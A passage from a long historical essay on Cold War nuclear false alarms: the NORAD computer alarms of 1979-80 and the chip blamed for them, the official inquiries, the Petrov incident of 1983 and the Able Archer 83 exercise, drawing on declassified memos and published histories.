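- Twelve minutes after it, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles. The duty officer there called a missile display conference, and shortly afterwards the screen showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already.
- The duty officer then raised the call to a threat assessment conference. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as part of the procedure for such a call, after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.
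- The conference ended after 32 minutes, and SAC stood down a minute later.

The president's airborne command post had taxied into position for take-off near Washington, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to the Pentagon. The senior watch officer held it there.

Everyone on the line apparently believed within minutes that the data were false. No sensor had reported anything, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were looking at different numbers. Hart and Goldwater explained that the Pentagon officer called the higher conference "as a way of terminating the incident". But the higher call put another command aircraft in the air, where it stayed for several hours.

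NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to catch the error. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and a program that engineers had added to recognise and stop it failed. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and the crews ran to their aircraft a second time. SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes, although NORAD had said at once that it had no confidence in the displays. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, reported that this alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference.

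The investigators blamed an integrated circuit in a device that formatted NORAD's results as messages. NORAD constantly sent the other posts messages to check that its lines were working. These used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so they stayed normal, and nobody at NORAD could see what the other posts were receiving.

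That explains most of the numbers, but not the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or the 6 that appeared on the Pentagon's screen on 6 June, since neither figure can be made from zeros and 2s.

Bomber crews reacted so fast partly because the Air Force had given up airborne alert, the practice that put the Goldsboro bombs in the air. Brown (1980) pointed this out to Carter in *False Missile Alerts*. Bombers waiting on the ground can escape an attack only if they move early, so SAC had to raise their readiness on any warning, however unlikely it might look afterwards. Ending airborne alert removed the danger of armed bombers crashing on patrol but made the force depend more on NORAD's computers.

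### Brzezinski's night call

The most famous story about the alarms is probably dated to the wrong night. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, recounted it in a 1996 memoir as Brzezinski had told it to him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing.

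The November alarm happened in the morning. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, puts its start at 8.50 a.m. in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the standard history of these incidents. Yet the National Security Archive's 2012 account dated this night-time call to 9 November 1979, and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) repeated the story for the fortieth anniversary.

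June 1980 fits better in some respects. The alarm of 3 June began at 2.26 a.m., and 2,200 looks very like a number produced by a chip that replaced zeros with 2s. Odom also followed that alarm by telephone. He wrote, "I monitored the call last night", and called it "eerie", but that would be a strangely mild description if he had rung Brzezinski three times that night about an apparent nuclear attack.

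Odom's files contain another candidate. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski about a call at four that morning, 3 October, when a radar indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer considered a call with Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but decided against it when no second radar confirmed the track. Odom assured Brzezinski, who plainly had not been called, that the switchboard could have connected him and the president instantly.

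The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) centres on this well-documented call. Brzezinski may have merged two or three episodes in memory, or there may have been a real call on 3 June that left no trace in the released papers. The date of the call bears on whether officials concealed it. Officials told the *New York Times* in November 1979 that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify senior people, and the Archive suspected in 2012 that they were hiding the call to Brzezinski. If there was no such call that day, they may have been telling the truth.

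### What officials told reporters and Moscow

The government wanted to keep the June alarms quiet but expected to fail. In *Missile Warning Incident*, a memo to Carter on the first alarm, Brzezinski enclosed the Pentagon's short account for the chairmen of the two armed services committees. He said it was brief enough to serve as a press release "if the incident leaks". The account mentioned the erroneous data, the engines that were started and the command aircraft over the Pacific, and added that overall US defence posture had not changed.

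Brown was far more worried in private than in the answers he drafted for the public. In a memo of 7 June he told Carter that the failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation "very serious". He promised to be "brutally honest internally" while pursuing the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". Six days later he sent Carter suggested replies to reporters' questions. In them he wrote that computers would sometimes produce misleading warnings, but that "human safeguards" would catch them all and there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of one.

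These statements don't contradict each other. Defense Secretary Brown believed throughout that officers would recognise a false warning, and on the evidence of these alarms he was right. But the public heard that the officers were reliable, not that Brown was losing confidence in their equipment or that the president's command aircraft had taxied for take-off on 3 June. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers could see the American alert on their own warning screens and respond with an alert of their own, which was a better question than the ones Brown had prepared for. An unnamed defence official could say only, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

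Soviet leaders had already complained in secret. On 14 November 1979 Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin delivered a message to Carter from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, about the alarm five days before. Brezhnev called it "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that there should be no errors in such matters. Press reports that nobody senior had been told alarmed him most. The State Department's Office of the Historian quotes his complaint that the incident had been reported "neither to you nor to the Secretary of Defense".

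The Pentagon drafted a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that US forces were under "reliable control". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought this gratuitously insulting. He told Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Vance reportedly also disliked the draft, but he had approved it by accident and did not want to reopen the matter. A junior official handed the reply to the Soviet embassy on 4 December. The Soviets answered that they had not been looking for an argument and had raised a "profound and natural concern".

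American officials were so prickly because NATO was about to decide whether to put new US nuclear missiles in western Europe. In the State Department's *TNF*, a telegram to the US mission at NATO headquarters, officials complained that Brezhnev had "not too subtly" questioned America's control of its forces, and gave the allies a reassuring account of the alarm. Admitting that Brezhnev had a point would have helped opponents of the missiles. The question of whether warning computers could start a war became a dispute about Soviet propaganda, and the public was shut out of it.

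The June alarms led to similar diplomacy. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) warned Edmund Muskie, who had replaced Vance, that the incidents would "inevitably raise concerns" at home and abroad about accidental nuclear war. He added that a Soviet complaint might be sharper now that the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. He didn't think a false alarm could cause an American attack, because the computer worked like a burglar alarm and took no part in decisions to retaliate. When Dobrynin brought up the false alarms on 16 June, Muskie likewise said that human judgement would prevent a war.

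### The Hart-Goldwater inquiry

On 20 June, John Stennis, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Hart visited NORAD and the Pentagon, and committee staff went to SAC. The two senators reported on 9 October, in classified and public versions.

The senators concluded that "in no way can it be said that the United States was close" to starting a nuclear war. The electronics had failed, but the people involved had judged the information correctly and prevented any irreversible step. The senators called the decision to start the bombers' engines prudent, since crews would have very little time to escape a real attack and senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before any bombing mission.

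This judgement is reasonable on what happened in June 1980 but weaker on what might have happened, because the senators did not ask how officers would have behaved in a crisis, or if a real Soviet missile test had coincided with the false display. They did notice "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were wrong. They worried that an enemy might feed stray data into the system just before a real attack, and that the officers might be too busy tracing the error to respond. Brown had also been concerned about a failure to react, and had told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause anyone to ignore a genuine one.

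The senators' recommendations concerned management. Three Air Force commands shared the upkeep of the warning system and a fourth developed its equipment, so the senators wanted the Secretary of Defense to study putting its resources under one commander. They also wanted to exempt warning computers from the government's ordinary procurement rules, which also covered machines for processing payroll and leave records. NORAD's current system dated from a 1968 concept and did not enter service until 1979. The senators asked to see the Air Force's review and suggested that the committee look into procurement rules for command systems in general. They proposed no change to the readiness of missiles or to the option of launching on warning.

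Congress returned to the subject in May 1981, when a House subcommittee under Jack Brooks held two days of hearings on the failures of NORAD's warning system and the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, published a report. GAO expected the repairs to prevent a repeat of either fault. It disagreed with the senators on procurement and found nothing in the computer-buying laws or regulations that would delay the planned upgrades. Brooks had a stake in this, because the 1965 law that Hart and Goldwater blamed was his own. Some of the last attention Congress gave the alarms therefore went to who was responsible for slow computer purchases.

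### The repairs

Engineers dealt with the specific faults quickly and, on the whole, well.

| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| NORAD tested software on the live warning computer | A separate test centre away from Cheyenne Mountain, in partial use from September 1980 |
| Line-check messages used the format of a real attack | A new format with no missile counts in it |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending to other posts | A display of outgoing messages, and an alarm if one reported an attack |
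| Nothing caught a message that changed on its way out | Error-detecting codes and a program that traced each message |
| SAC's duty officer alerted crews on any sign of attack | An instruction, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first |
| Posts had to ring each other to compare screens | A voice line kept permanently open |

Investigators searched thoroughly for the cause. Four laboratories and contractors examined the tarnish on the suspect chip's pins, and all concluded that it was unrelated to the failure. A check of more than 400 circuits found wiring errors, none of which had caused an alarm.

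None of this required a new policy, and the costs fell within existing Air Force programmes. Hart and Goldwater's list gives completion dates and funding status for the remaining upgrades, but not prices. Most were funded, and the last, a replacement for a 20-year-old routing device, was due in March 1983. The test centre is the clearest example of the alarms' effect. Before November 1979, NORAD could not get funds for a separate test system. Afterwards, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months went through in less than two. DeLeo and colleagues would call this instrumental learning.

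### Why the reaction stopped there

Reporters learned of the suspect chip from a Pentagon briefing in mid-June 1980, and the *New York Times* of 18 June traced the alarms to an item costing 46 cents. That detail is still repeated, and it made the problem sound small. People who hear that a cheap part failed expect someone to replace it. But a better message format would have made the same failure harmless, and the chip had nothing to do with the November alarm. Sagan, who blames the organisation more than the part, makes this objection to the official account.

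Officials were less sure than the newspapers that the chip was to blame. The task force had told Brown that the chip was the most likely cause. In July Brown reported that NORAD had not been able to make it fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Carter approved the report, which also warned that some unrelated fault might one day cause another false alert.

The alarms also had to compete with other events for attention. Iranian students had seized the US embassy in Tehran five days before the November alarm, and the hostages dominated the news for the rest of Carter's presidency. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and Carter withdrew the SALT II arms treaty from the Senate's consideration. The alarm of 3 June fell on the last day of the Democratic primaries. But these events can't be the whole explanation, because the June alarms did attract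 attention. In the days after the second June alarm, Odom told Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the alarms were creating "public perception and political problems" and that the president needed an outside commission at once.

By July the pressure had gone. Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's domestic policy adviser, thought a White House study of accidental nuclear war might help the president politically by showing him in charge. In *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, Odom (1980) now argued against it. He knew of no "ground swell demand" for a study in the press or elsewhere, and staff had so far kept the matter "away from the White House and in the Pentagon where it belongs". He warned that a study would attract "quacks", reduce public confidence, and lead to arguments about the weakness of command systems that the administration could not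 win. The memo is good evidence that officials deliberately contained the issue and that doing so took little effort.

Between those two memos, the public learned about the faulty chip, a Senate inquiry got under way, and the Pentagon briefed the relevant committee chairmen. The election may partly explain why little changed beyond the computer repairs. Carter's Republican opponents were attacking him for weakness towards the Soviet Union, so they had little reason to demand that he make nuclear forces less ready, and his own staff had good reason to avoid the subject.

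Odom's June memo also proposed a remedy that he had already wanted. He urged Carter to sign a new directive on nuclear targeting and to expand a programme to help the president and the command network survive an attack. He compared the existing war plan to those of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. A stronger command system would let the president absorb a first strike and respond later, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". This was a serious answer to the danger of false warnings, since a president who can wait has less need to trust a computer. It also meant more money for nuclear forces and more detailed plans for using them.

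Carter signed a directive on continuity of government on 30 June 1980 and the targeting directive on 25 July. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on Carter's national security policy says the false alarms intensified existing concern about command systems. After a trip to NORAD in August 1978, Brzezinski had told Carter that these systems needed improvement, and a military exercise that October had added to the worry. The alarms therefore helped advance a policy that was already under way, much as Kingdon would have expected. Reagan made command and communications a priority of his strategic programme in 1981.

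Campaigners wanted a different solution, but for most of them the alarms came too early. The movement for a freeze on nuclear weapons was only starting in 1980, and its mass demonstration in New York was not until June 1982. By then engineers had fixed the chip and Congress had finished with the subject. The alarms still gave the movement a useful example because they happened without anyone's bad intentions. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of discussions among researchers in California in 1981, used them to argue that no programmer could guarantee a warning system well enough to justify launching missiles in response to its warnings.

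The alarms are still used politically mainly to argue against launch on warning. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became a leading critic of high alert, argued that the United States had weakened its safeguards in the late 1970s, when it added the option of launching during an attack to its war plans. He and others wanted the land-based Minuteman missiles taken off immediate readiness so that a false warning could not lead to a launch within minutes. Daniel Ellsberg, who had earlier spoken up about Goldsboro, was still protesting against the Minuteman at a California test base in 2012. In 2019, Inter Press Service used the November 1979 alarm to criticise current launch policies. Its article opened with Brzezinski's night call, as most such articles do, but the case against launch on warning is just as strong without the call, because officers did start bomber engines twice in four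 days over a fault in a message.

### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

The Hollywood film *WarGames* came out on 3 June 1983, exactly three years after the chip failed. In it, a teenager dials into a NORAD computer, thinks he has found a game, and starts a simulated Soviet attack that officers in Cheyenne Mountain mistake for a real one. The screens full of simulated missiles closely resemble those of November 1979, though in the film an intruder causes the false alarm.

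Reagan watched the film at Camp David the next evening. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory* (2016). A few days later, Reagan described the plot to a meeting of advisers and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Officials began a review, and in September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of telecommunications and computers. It gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, a leading role in securing government systems.

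According to Kaplan, a film prompted a presidential directive, though the real alarms had led to no directive on computer security. The two problems were different, however. Reagan had asked about break-ins, and the directive dealt with break-ins and eavesdropping, while the 1979 and 1980 faults came from inside NORAD and engineers had already repaired them. Carter had also responded sensibly to the June fact sheet, asking whether the two computer systems were connected and what had triggered the display. Reagan's directive replaced one on telecommunications security that Carter had signed in 1977.

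*WarGames* let audiences watch a false attack appear on warning screens, which the Hart-Goldwater report could not do. Nobody outside the command posts had experienced the real false alarms, whereas the false missile alert of 2018 reached people across Hawaii on their phones. The film changed policy on computer security but not on launch on warning. The resulting directive met opposition in Congress because it extended the National Security Agency's reach into civilian computers, and Brooks, who had held the NORAD hearings, was among its opponents. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave responsibility for most civilian government systems to the National Bureau of Standards.

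## Why did the world not hear of the Petrov incident for a decade?

The Soviet military hid the alarm of 26 September 1983 far more completely than the US government hid Goldsboro or the NORAD alarms. The alarm left no wreckage, nobody leaked it, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not even tell his wife for ten years. Secrecy is enough to explain the public silence in 1983, but it does not explain why the later publicity, including prizes for Petrov, a film and an annual day of remembrance, has not visibly changed how any country responds to missile warnings.

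### Five launches from Montana

Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave the leadership at most 15 minutes of warning. To roughly double that time, the Soviet Union built Oko ("eye"), a set of satellites that detected the heat of rocket exhaust. The military accepted Oko for service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Forden, Podvig and Postol counted nine satellites in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), while Podvig counts seven working satellites in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). The satellites observed the US missile fields in turn and sent their data to Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow.

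Shortly after midnight the bunker's computers reported a launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and then four more. Thirty years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov recalled that a siren howled while he sat for a few seconds staring at a red screen with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". As the reports accumulated, it changed the warning from "launch" to "missile strike".

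Forden and colleagues worked out the probable cause from the position of the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, which was almost 32,000 km up and viewed Montana at a grazing angle. The designers had chosen this angle because sunlight reflected from the ground would have to pass through a great deal of air, which would absorb most of it. But the autumn equinox had passed only days before, and a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom led directly to the sun. High clouds over the base would have reflected the light like mirrors, with much less air above them to absorb it. As different clouds reflected the sunlight, the computer counted more launches.

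Forden and colleagues called this a guess. It agrees with Podvig's account of the official Soviet investigation, which found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

### What Petrov did, and how we know

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. But operators also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors and saw no launch. Petrov telephoned the command centre of the early-warning army, the next level up, and reported that the alarm was false.

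Almost everything known about Petrov's reasons comes from interviews he gave 15 or more years later. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve a huge number of missiles, and he saw only five. He also knew the system's weaknesses, since his main job was improving its software. He told the BBC that the alert looked too good, because it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure that this was possible in the circumstances.

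Several accounts add that Soviet radars had detected nothing. This would have been weak evidence at the time, because Petrov had ten minutes to decide, according to Russia Matters, and missiles from Montana would still have been below the radars' horizon. He put the odds of a real attack at 50-50 and felt relief only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded. He believed that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm, because he alone had a civilian education. Nobody can test what his colleagues would have done, and Petrov had himself trained at a military engineering academy in Kiev.

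Accounts differ even on whether Petrov reported anything. The BBC's article begins with him deciding not to tell his superiors and later describes him telephoning headquarters about a malfunction. Forden and colleagues wrote that he "took no action". A Sun Journal report (2004) describes him holding an intercom to his staff in one hand and a telephone to his bosses in the other. These accounts are compatible if what he declined to do was confirm an attack.

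Podvig thinks the computer's alarm had already gone automatically to the General Staff, the top of the military command. According to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsigned list, it stopped at the early-warning system's own command post. Podvig's version is more likely, because Petrov remembered senior officers calling him for information, though we have only his word for that too.

Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces and heard Petrov's report that night, later corroborated the basic facts in his memoirs. He described the alarm and the investigation, and wrote that Petrov had acted correctly. No second witness supports Petrov's account of what he thought in the bunker or why the army treated him as it did.

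### Would the Soviet Union have launched?

In the popular version, the Soviet Union would have attacked almost automatically if Petrov had confirmed the warning. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Petrov Day*, a 2014 ethics blog post, describes launch on warning as the official Soviet strategy. *The Man Who Saved the World Finally Recognized* (Lebedev, 2004) even describes a red button marked "START" in front of Petrov.

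Podvig, who has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, believes this is wrong. He describes a procedure with many more steps:

1. The satellite bunker passes an alarm to the early-warning army, which passes it with its own assessment to the Air Defence Forces and then to the General Staff.
2. The General Staff checks the alarm and sets up a conference call with the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
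3. If they agree, they issue a "preliminary command". This switches on the channels that carry a launch order, which do not work in peacetime.
4. Everyone waits for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
5. The leaders order a launch, or decide not to.

Petrov worked at the first step. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

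Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. They had no radars close to the United States, so warnings would come too late to be much use. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. The planners also thought a small surviving force would be enough. According to an estimate in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

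Earlier mistakes support Podvig's case. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme on the live computer to impress a visiting party official. This set off an alarm of a missile attack from China. The alarm reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty missile command posts. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. Neither error started the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

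Others thought the danger was much greater. Bruce Blair, the critic of high alert, said the Soviet system was "geared to expect an attack" in the autumn of 1983. He thought its leaders would have had a couple of minutes to decide and would have chosen to retaliate. Podvig himself was more worried in 2000, when he, Forden and Postol wrote in an article that the incident was "all but disastrous" and that it was unclear who could have ordered a launch.

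Podvig's later view has better evidence, but it depends on people following the rules under extreme pressure. He admits that almost no documents about Soviet nuclear accidents exist, and that the system was technically capable of launching on warning. The preliminary command would also have been dangerous, because it would have allowed at least one reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. If the leadership had believed the satellites, it could have removed one of the main barriers to a launch by issuing that command, at the time when another mistake would have been most dangerous.

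Petrov quickly and correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false, without knowing what they would do if he reported an attack. He probably did not prevent a war that was otherwise about to start.

### Why nobody could take it up

A high-level commission investigated and reported to the defence minister. According to Petrov, Votintsev first praised him, and then the investigators pressed him on why he had not written up his log during the alarm. He received a reprimand for it. He believed they wanted to blame human error so that nobody had to admit the military had rushed Oko into service.

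Petrov told an interviewer in 2004 that he got no medal because, if the army had rewarded him, "someone would have had to take the rap", probably including the influential scientists who had designed the system. They were particularly proud that computers, not people, assessed the data, so an award for disbelieving the computer would have embarrassed them. This motive is plausible, but no record of the commission's reasoning has emerged to confirm it.

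Some later accounts exaggerate Petrov's punishment. He said in a story that ran in the Sun Journal that nobody had persecuted him and that he kept commanding shifts in the bunker, though he got no further promotion. He left the military in 1984 for a technical job on satellites, and retired in 1993 to look after his sick wife.

Unlike the United States at the time of the NORAD alarms, the Soviet Union had no independent newspapers to receive a leak and no opposition politicians to demand an inquiry. Petrov also kept quiet because he thought the failure was "shameful for the Soviet army". Disclosure would have made the government look hypocritical too, because Brezhnev had complained to Carter about the alarm of November 1979 less than two years after the false report of an attack from China reached his own General Staff. In March 1979, Soviet operators had caused another false alarm by letting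 a practice trajectory into the live computer.

No outsider had any reason to suspect that something had gone wrong at Serpukhov-15. By contrast, the Soviet government could not hide the loss of a South Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter shot down on 1 September 1983, killing 269 people. The airline and the passengers' relatives were looking for the plane, and the whole world knew what had happened almost at once.

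Western publics would have been receptive to the news, because by the autumn of 1983 millions were worried about nuclear war. That November *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, became one of the most-watched television broadcasts ever. In Kingdon's terms, the political mood was favourable and proposals were available, but nobody outside the Soviet military knew about the event. This makes the Petrov alarm the best evidence so far that secrecy can stop a near-miss from becoming a focusing event. Even if the news had come out, though, Western governments might have treated it as proof that Soviet technology was bad and left their own missiles as they were.

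### The repairs

Soviet engineers rewrote the software to filter out reflected sunlight. According to Forden and colleagues, the next year the Soviet Union apparently also began using a satellite high above the eastern Atlantic to watch the American missile fields from a second angle. The sun could not dazzle satellites at both angles at once. According to one semi-official Russian history, the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer.

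The *Sun Journal* also reported that officials blamed computer assembly technicians in Moldova and moved all satellite assembly to Ukraine. That blame is hard to reconcile with a fault caused by sunlight and software, and the technicians may have been easier to blame than the designers.

No known record shows that the leadership reconsidered how far to rely on early warning. During the 1980s it was moving towards launching missiles while an attack was still under way, which gave early warning a larger role. Podvig thinks secrecy between different parts of the nuclear forces probably made it harder to learn from incidents, but says outsiders don't know how much they did learn. He also argues that the equipment's poor reputation had protected everyone, because operators who expected malfunctions were slower to believe an alarm. Better satellites might have made them less sceptical.

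### The first disclosure: 1993 or 1998?

Votintsev's memoirs, which many reference works say first made the incident public in 1998, came out in 1993. Podvig, who cites them for the commission's findings, lists them as a series in the Russian journal *Voenno-istoricheskii zhurnal* ("Military History Journal"), numbers 8 to 11 of 1993. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), quotes a different passage from the September 1993 issue, which independently confirms that the series was in print by then. Petrov's statement that he kept silent for ten years is also consistent with the 1993 date.

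The later date probably comes from the foreign press. The BBC's Moscow correspondent interviewed Petrov in October 1998, and David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* told the story to American readers on 10 February 1999, under the headline "I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut". Readers of a Russian military journal therefore learned of the incident after ten years, and almost everyone else after about fifteen. The Soviet Union no longer existed by 1993, its engineers had dealt with the fault long before 1999, and nobody remained in office to answer for it.

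### From bunker to Petrov Day

Petrov became famous slowly. When Libak interviewed him for a Danish newspaper (*Nuclear War*, 2004), he was living in Fryazino, a town near Moscow, and an admirer noted on a website that few people knew of him. In May 2004 the Association of World Citizens, a small peace group based in San Francisco, gave him an award and $1,000. A leading member of the human rights organisation Memorial presented the prize at a ceremony in Moscow (Mattern, *Forgotten Hero Honored*, 2004).

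A Danish company, Statement Film, decided to make a film about Petrov after hearing about the ceremony. According to Scoop's *Five Minutes to Save the World*, written by one of the organisers, the company then asked for a second award, which Petrov received at the United Nations in New York in 2006. It also arranged for the newsreader Walter Cronkite to interview him. The film, *The Man Who Saved the World*, reached cinemas in 2014. Petrov won the Dresden Prize in 2013, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, gave his family $50,000 in 2018, the year after he died.

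Online communities now mark Petrov Day every 26 September. It began with a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who urged readers to "take a minute to not destroy the world". Petrov himself played down his role, saying in 2004 that "foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism".

The story is easy to like because it is about one man making one decision on one night, and readers need no knowledge of missile policy to follow it. It also offends hardly anyone. The US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, a page for visitors to a preserved American missile site, honours a Soviet officer without questioning why American missiles are ready to launch within minutes. *The Man Who Saved the World*, from NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, presents him as someone who had a gut feeling and paused. A reader could reasonably conclude that the world needs more people like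 Petrov, but that gives governments little to act on, and campaigners for nuclear treaties have had to supply the policy demands themselves.

When Petrov received his first award, the incident was public and a remedy existed. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* (2004) opened with his night in the bunker, then described a Clinton-era plan, stalled by bureaucracy, to improve American and Russian early warning. But the Cold War was over, and few politicians felt urgency about accidental nuclear war.

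The belief that Petrov alone prevented a launch also obscures the most useful lesson for policy. If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union was fairly safe from this false alarm because its leaders planned to wait for explosions before firing. Russia's published nuclear doctrine has since moved away from waiting. The 2020 version allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 the government extended this to a mass attack by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig doubts that actual procedures have changed much, but he is sure that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

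## Did Able Archer 83 change policy without the public knowing?

Just over five weeks after Petrov's false alarm, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert during Able Archer 83, a NATO nuclear exercise. American intelligence officers noticed part of the alert at the time, but in 1984 their agencies concluded that it did not reflect a real fear of war. In 1990 an official review concluded that the danger might have been serious after all. By then Ronald Reagan had long since turned from denouncing the Soviet Union to negotiating with it. The alert was probably one of several causes of that change, though the evidence for its influence is stronger for the summer of 1984 than for the weeks after the exercise. If it did influence Reagan, Able Archer 83 had a larger political effect than the other three near-misses, and the public did not know about it at the time.

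### The exercise

Every autumn NATO held a long series of manoeuvres called Autumn Forge. In 1983 the series included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe, on 170 flights under radio silence. It ended with Able Archer, a command-post exercise in which headquarters practised asking for permission to use nuclear weapons and passing on the order, without moving troops. The exercise finished on 11 November. Accounts of its start date range from 2 to 7 November, perhaps because some include the preliminary messages.

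In the planners' scenario, as Miles describes it, war spread from the Middle East, and Soviet troops invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO replied with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on cities in eastern Europe. When those strikes failed to stop the advance, NATO launched an all-out attack.

NATO ran this exercise every year, and Soviet intelligence knew it well, but the National Security Archive (2025) quotes a British intelligence summary from March 1984 that lists three changes in the 1983 version. NATO had substantially altered the procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war. Headquarters sent more messages to the units below them. The imaginary forces, which in earlier years had started on General Alert, the highest stage, now started at normal readiness and were moved up one stage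 at a time by messages. Anyone listening in would have heard something closer to real preparations for war.

*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads, and that participants several times mistakenly called B-52 flights "strikes". However, according to Miles, the National Security Council kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

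US-Soviet relations were already very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, believed they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. In 1981, as head of the KGB, he had told his officers that their main objective was to detect any preparations for a nuclear strike. The programme that followed was called RYaN, the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 KGB headquarters warned its stations abroad that an attack might come "under the guise of maneuvers", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018).

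### What Soviet forces did

Much of what is public about the alert comes from Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who headed intelligence for US Air Forces in Europe at the time. He described it in a January 1989 memo, which the State Department printed in an *Editorial Note* to its official history of Reagan's Soviet policy.

On the evening of 2 November, Perroots wrote, the Soviet air force put its fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany on heightened alert. Command posts were to work round the clock. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it ready to attack at 30 minutes' notice, which would have meant at least 108 aircraft if every regiment received the order. One squadron asked to fly without its electronic jamming pods because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts concluded that it was loading a set of weapons it had never carried before. History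 News Network states outright that the orders were to load nuclear bombs.

The second half of the picture arrived a month late. On 2 December the National Security Agency reported that the head of the Soviet air forces had also put the whole of the 4th Air Army, which was based in Poland, on alert. This had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The 1990 review added further measures, which Jones and colleagues list:

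- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.
- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier exercises.
- All other flying stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat.

The American warning system missed most of this. The halt in flying began after dark on a Wednesday. Two days without flights were followed by a weekend, and the Monday was 7 November, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution, so there was always an innocent explanation. Analysts raised a formal warning only on about 9 November, a week into the halt, when photographs showed fully armed fighters at a base in East Germany.

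### Perroots's advice

Perroots read the first report on the morning of 5 November and took it to his commander, General Billy Minter. He told Minter that there was unusual activity in East Germany, probably in reaction to the exercise. Minter asked whether to prepare more of his own aircraft for combat. Perroots answered that the evidence did not justify doing so but that they should watch carefully, and Minter kept the alert level unchanged.

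American bases, including Perroots's own at Ramstein, were at that moment simulating the preparation of aircraft for war as part of the exercise. If they had started preparing aircraft for real, Soviet observers would have seen the change. Perroots later learned that KGB analysts had expected a Western attack to begin from "State Orange", the NATO alert stage that the exercise was simulating that day.

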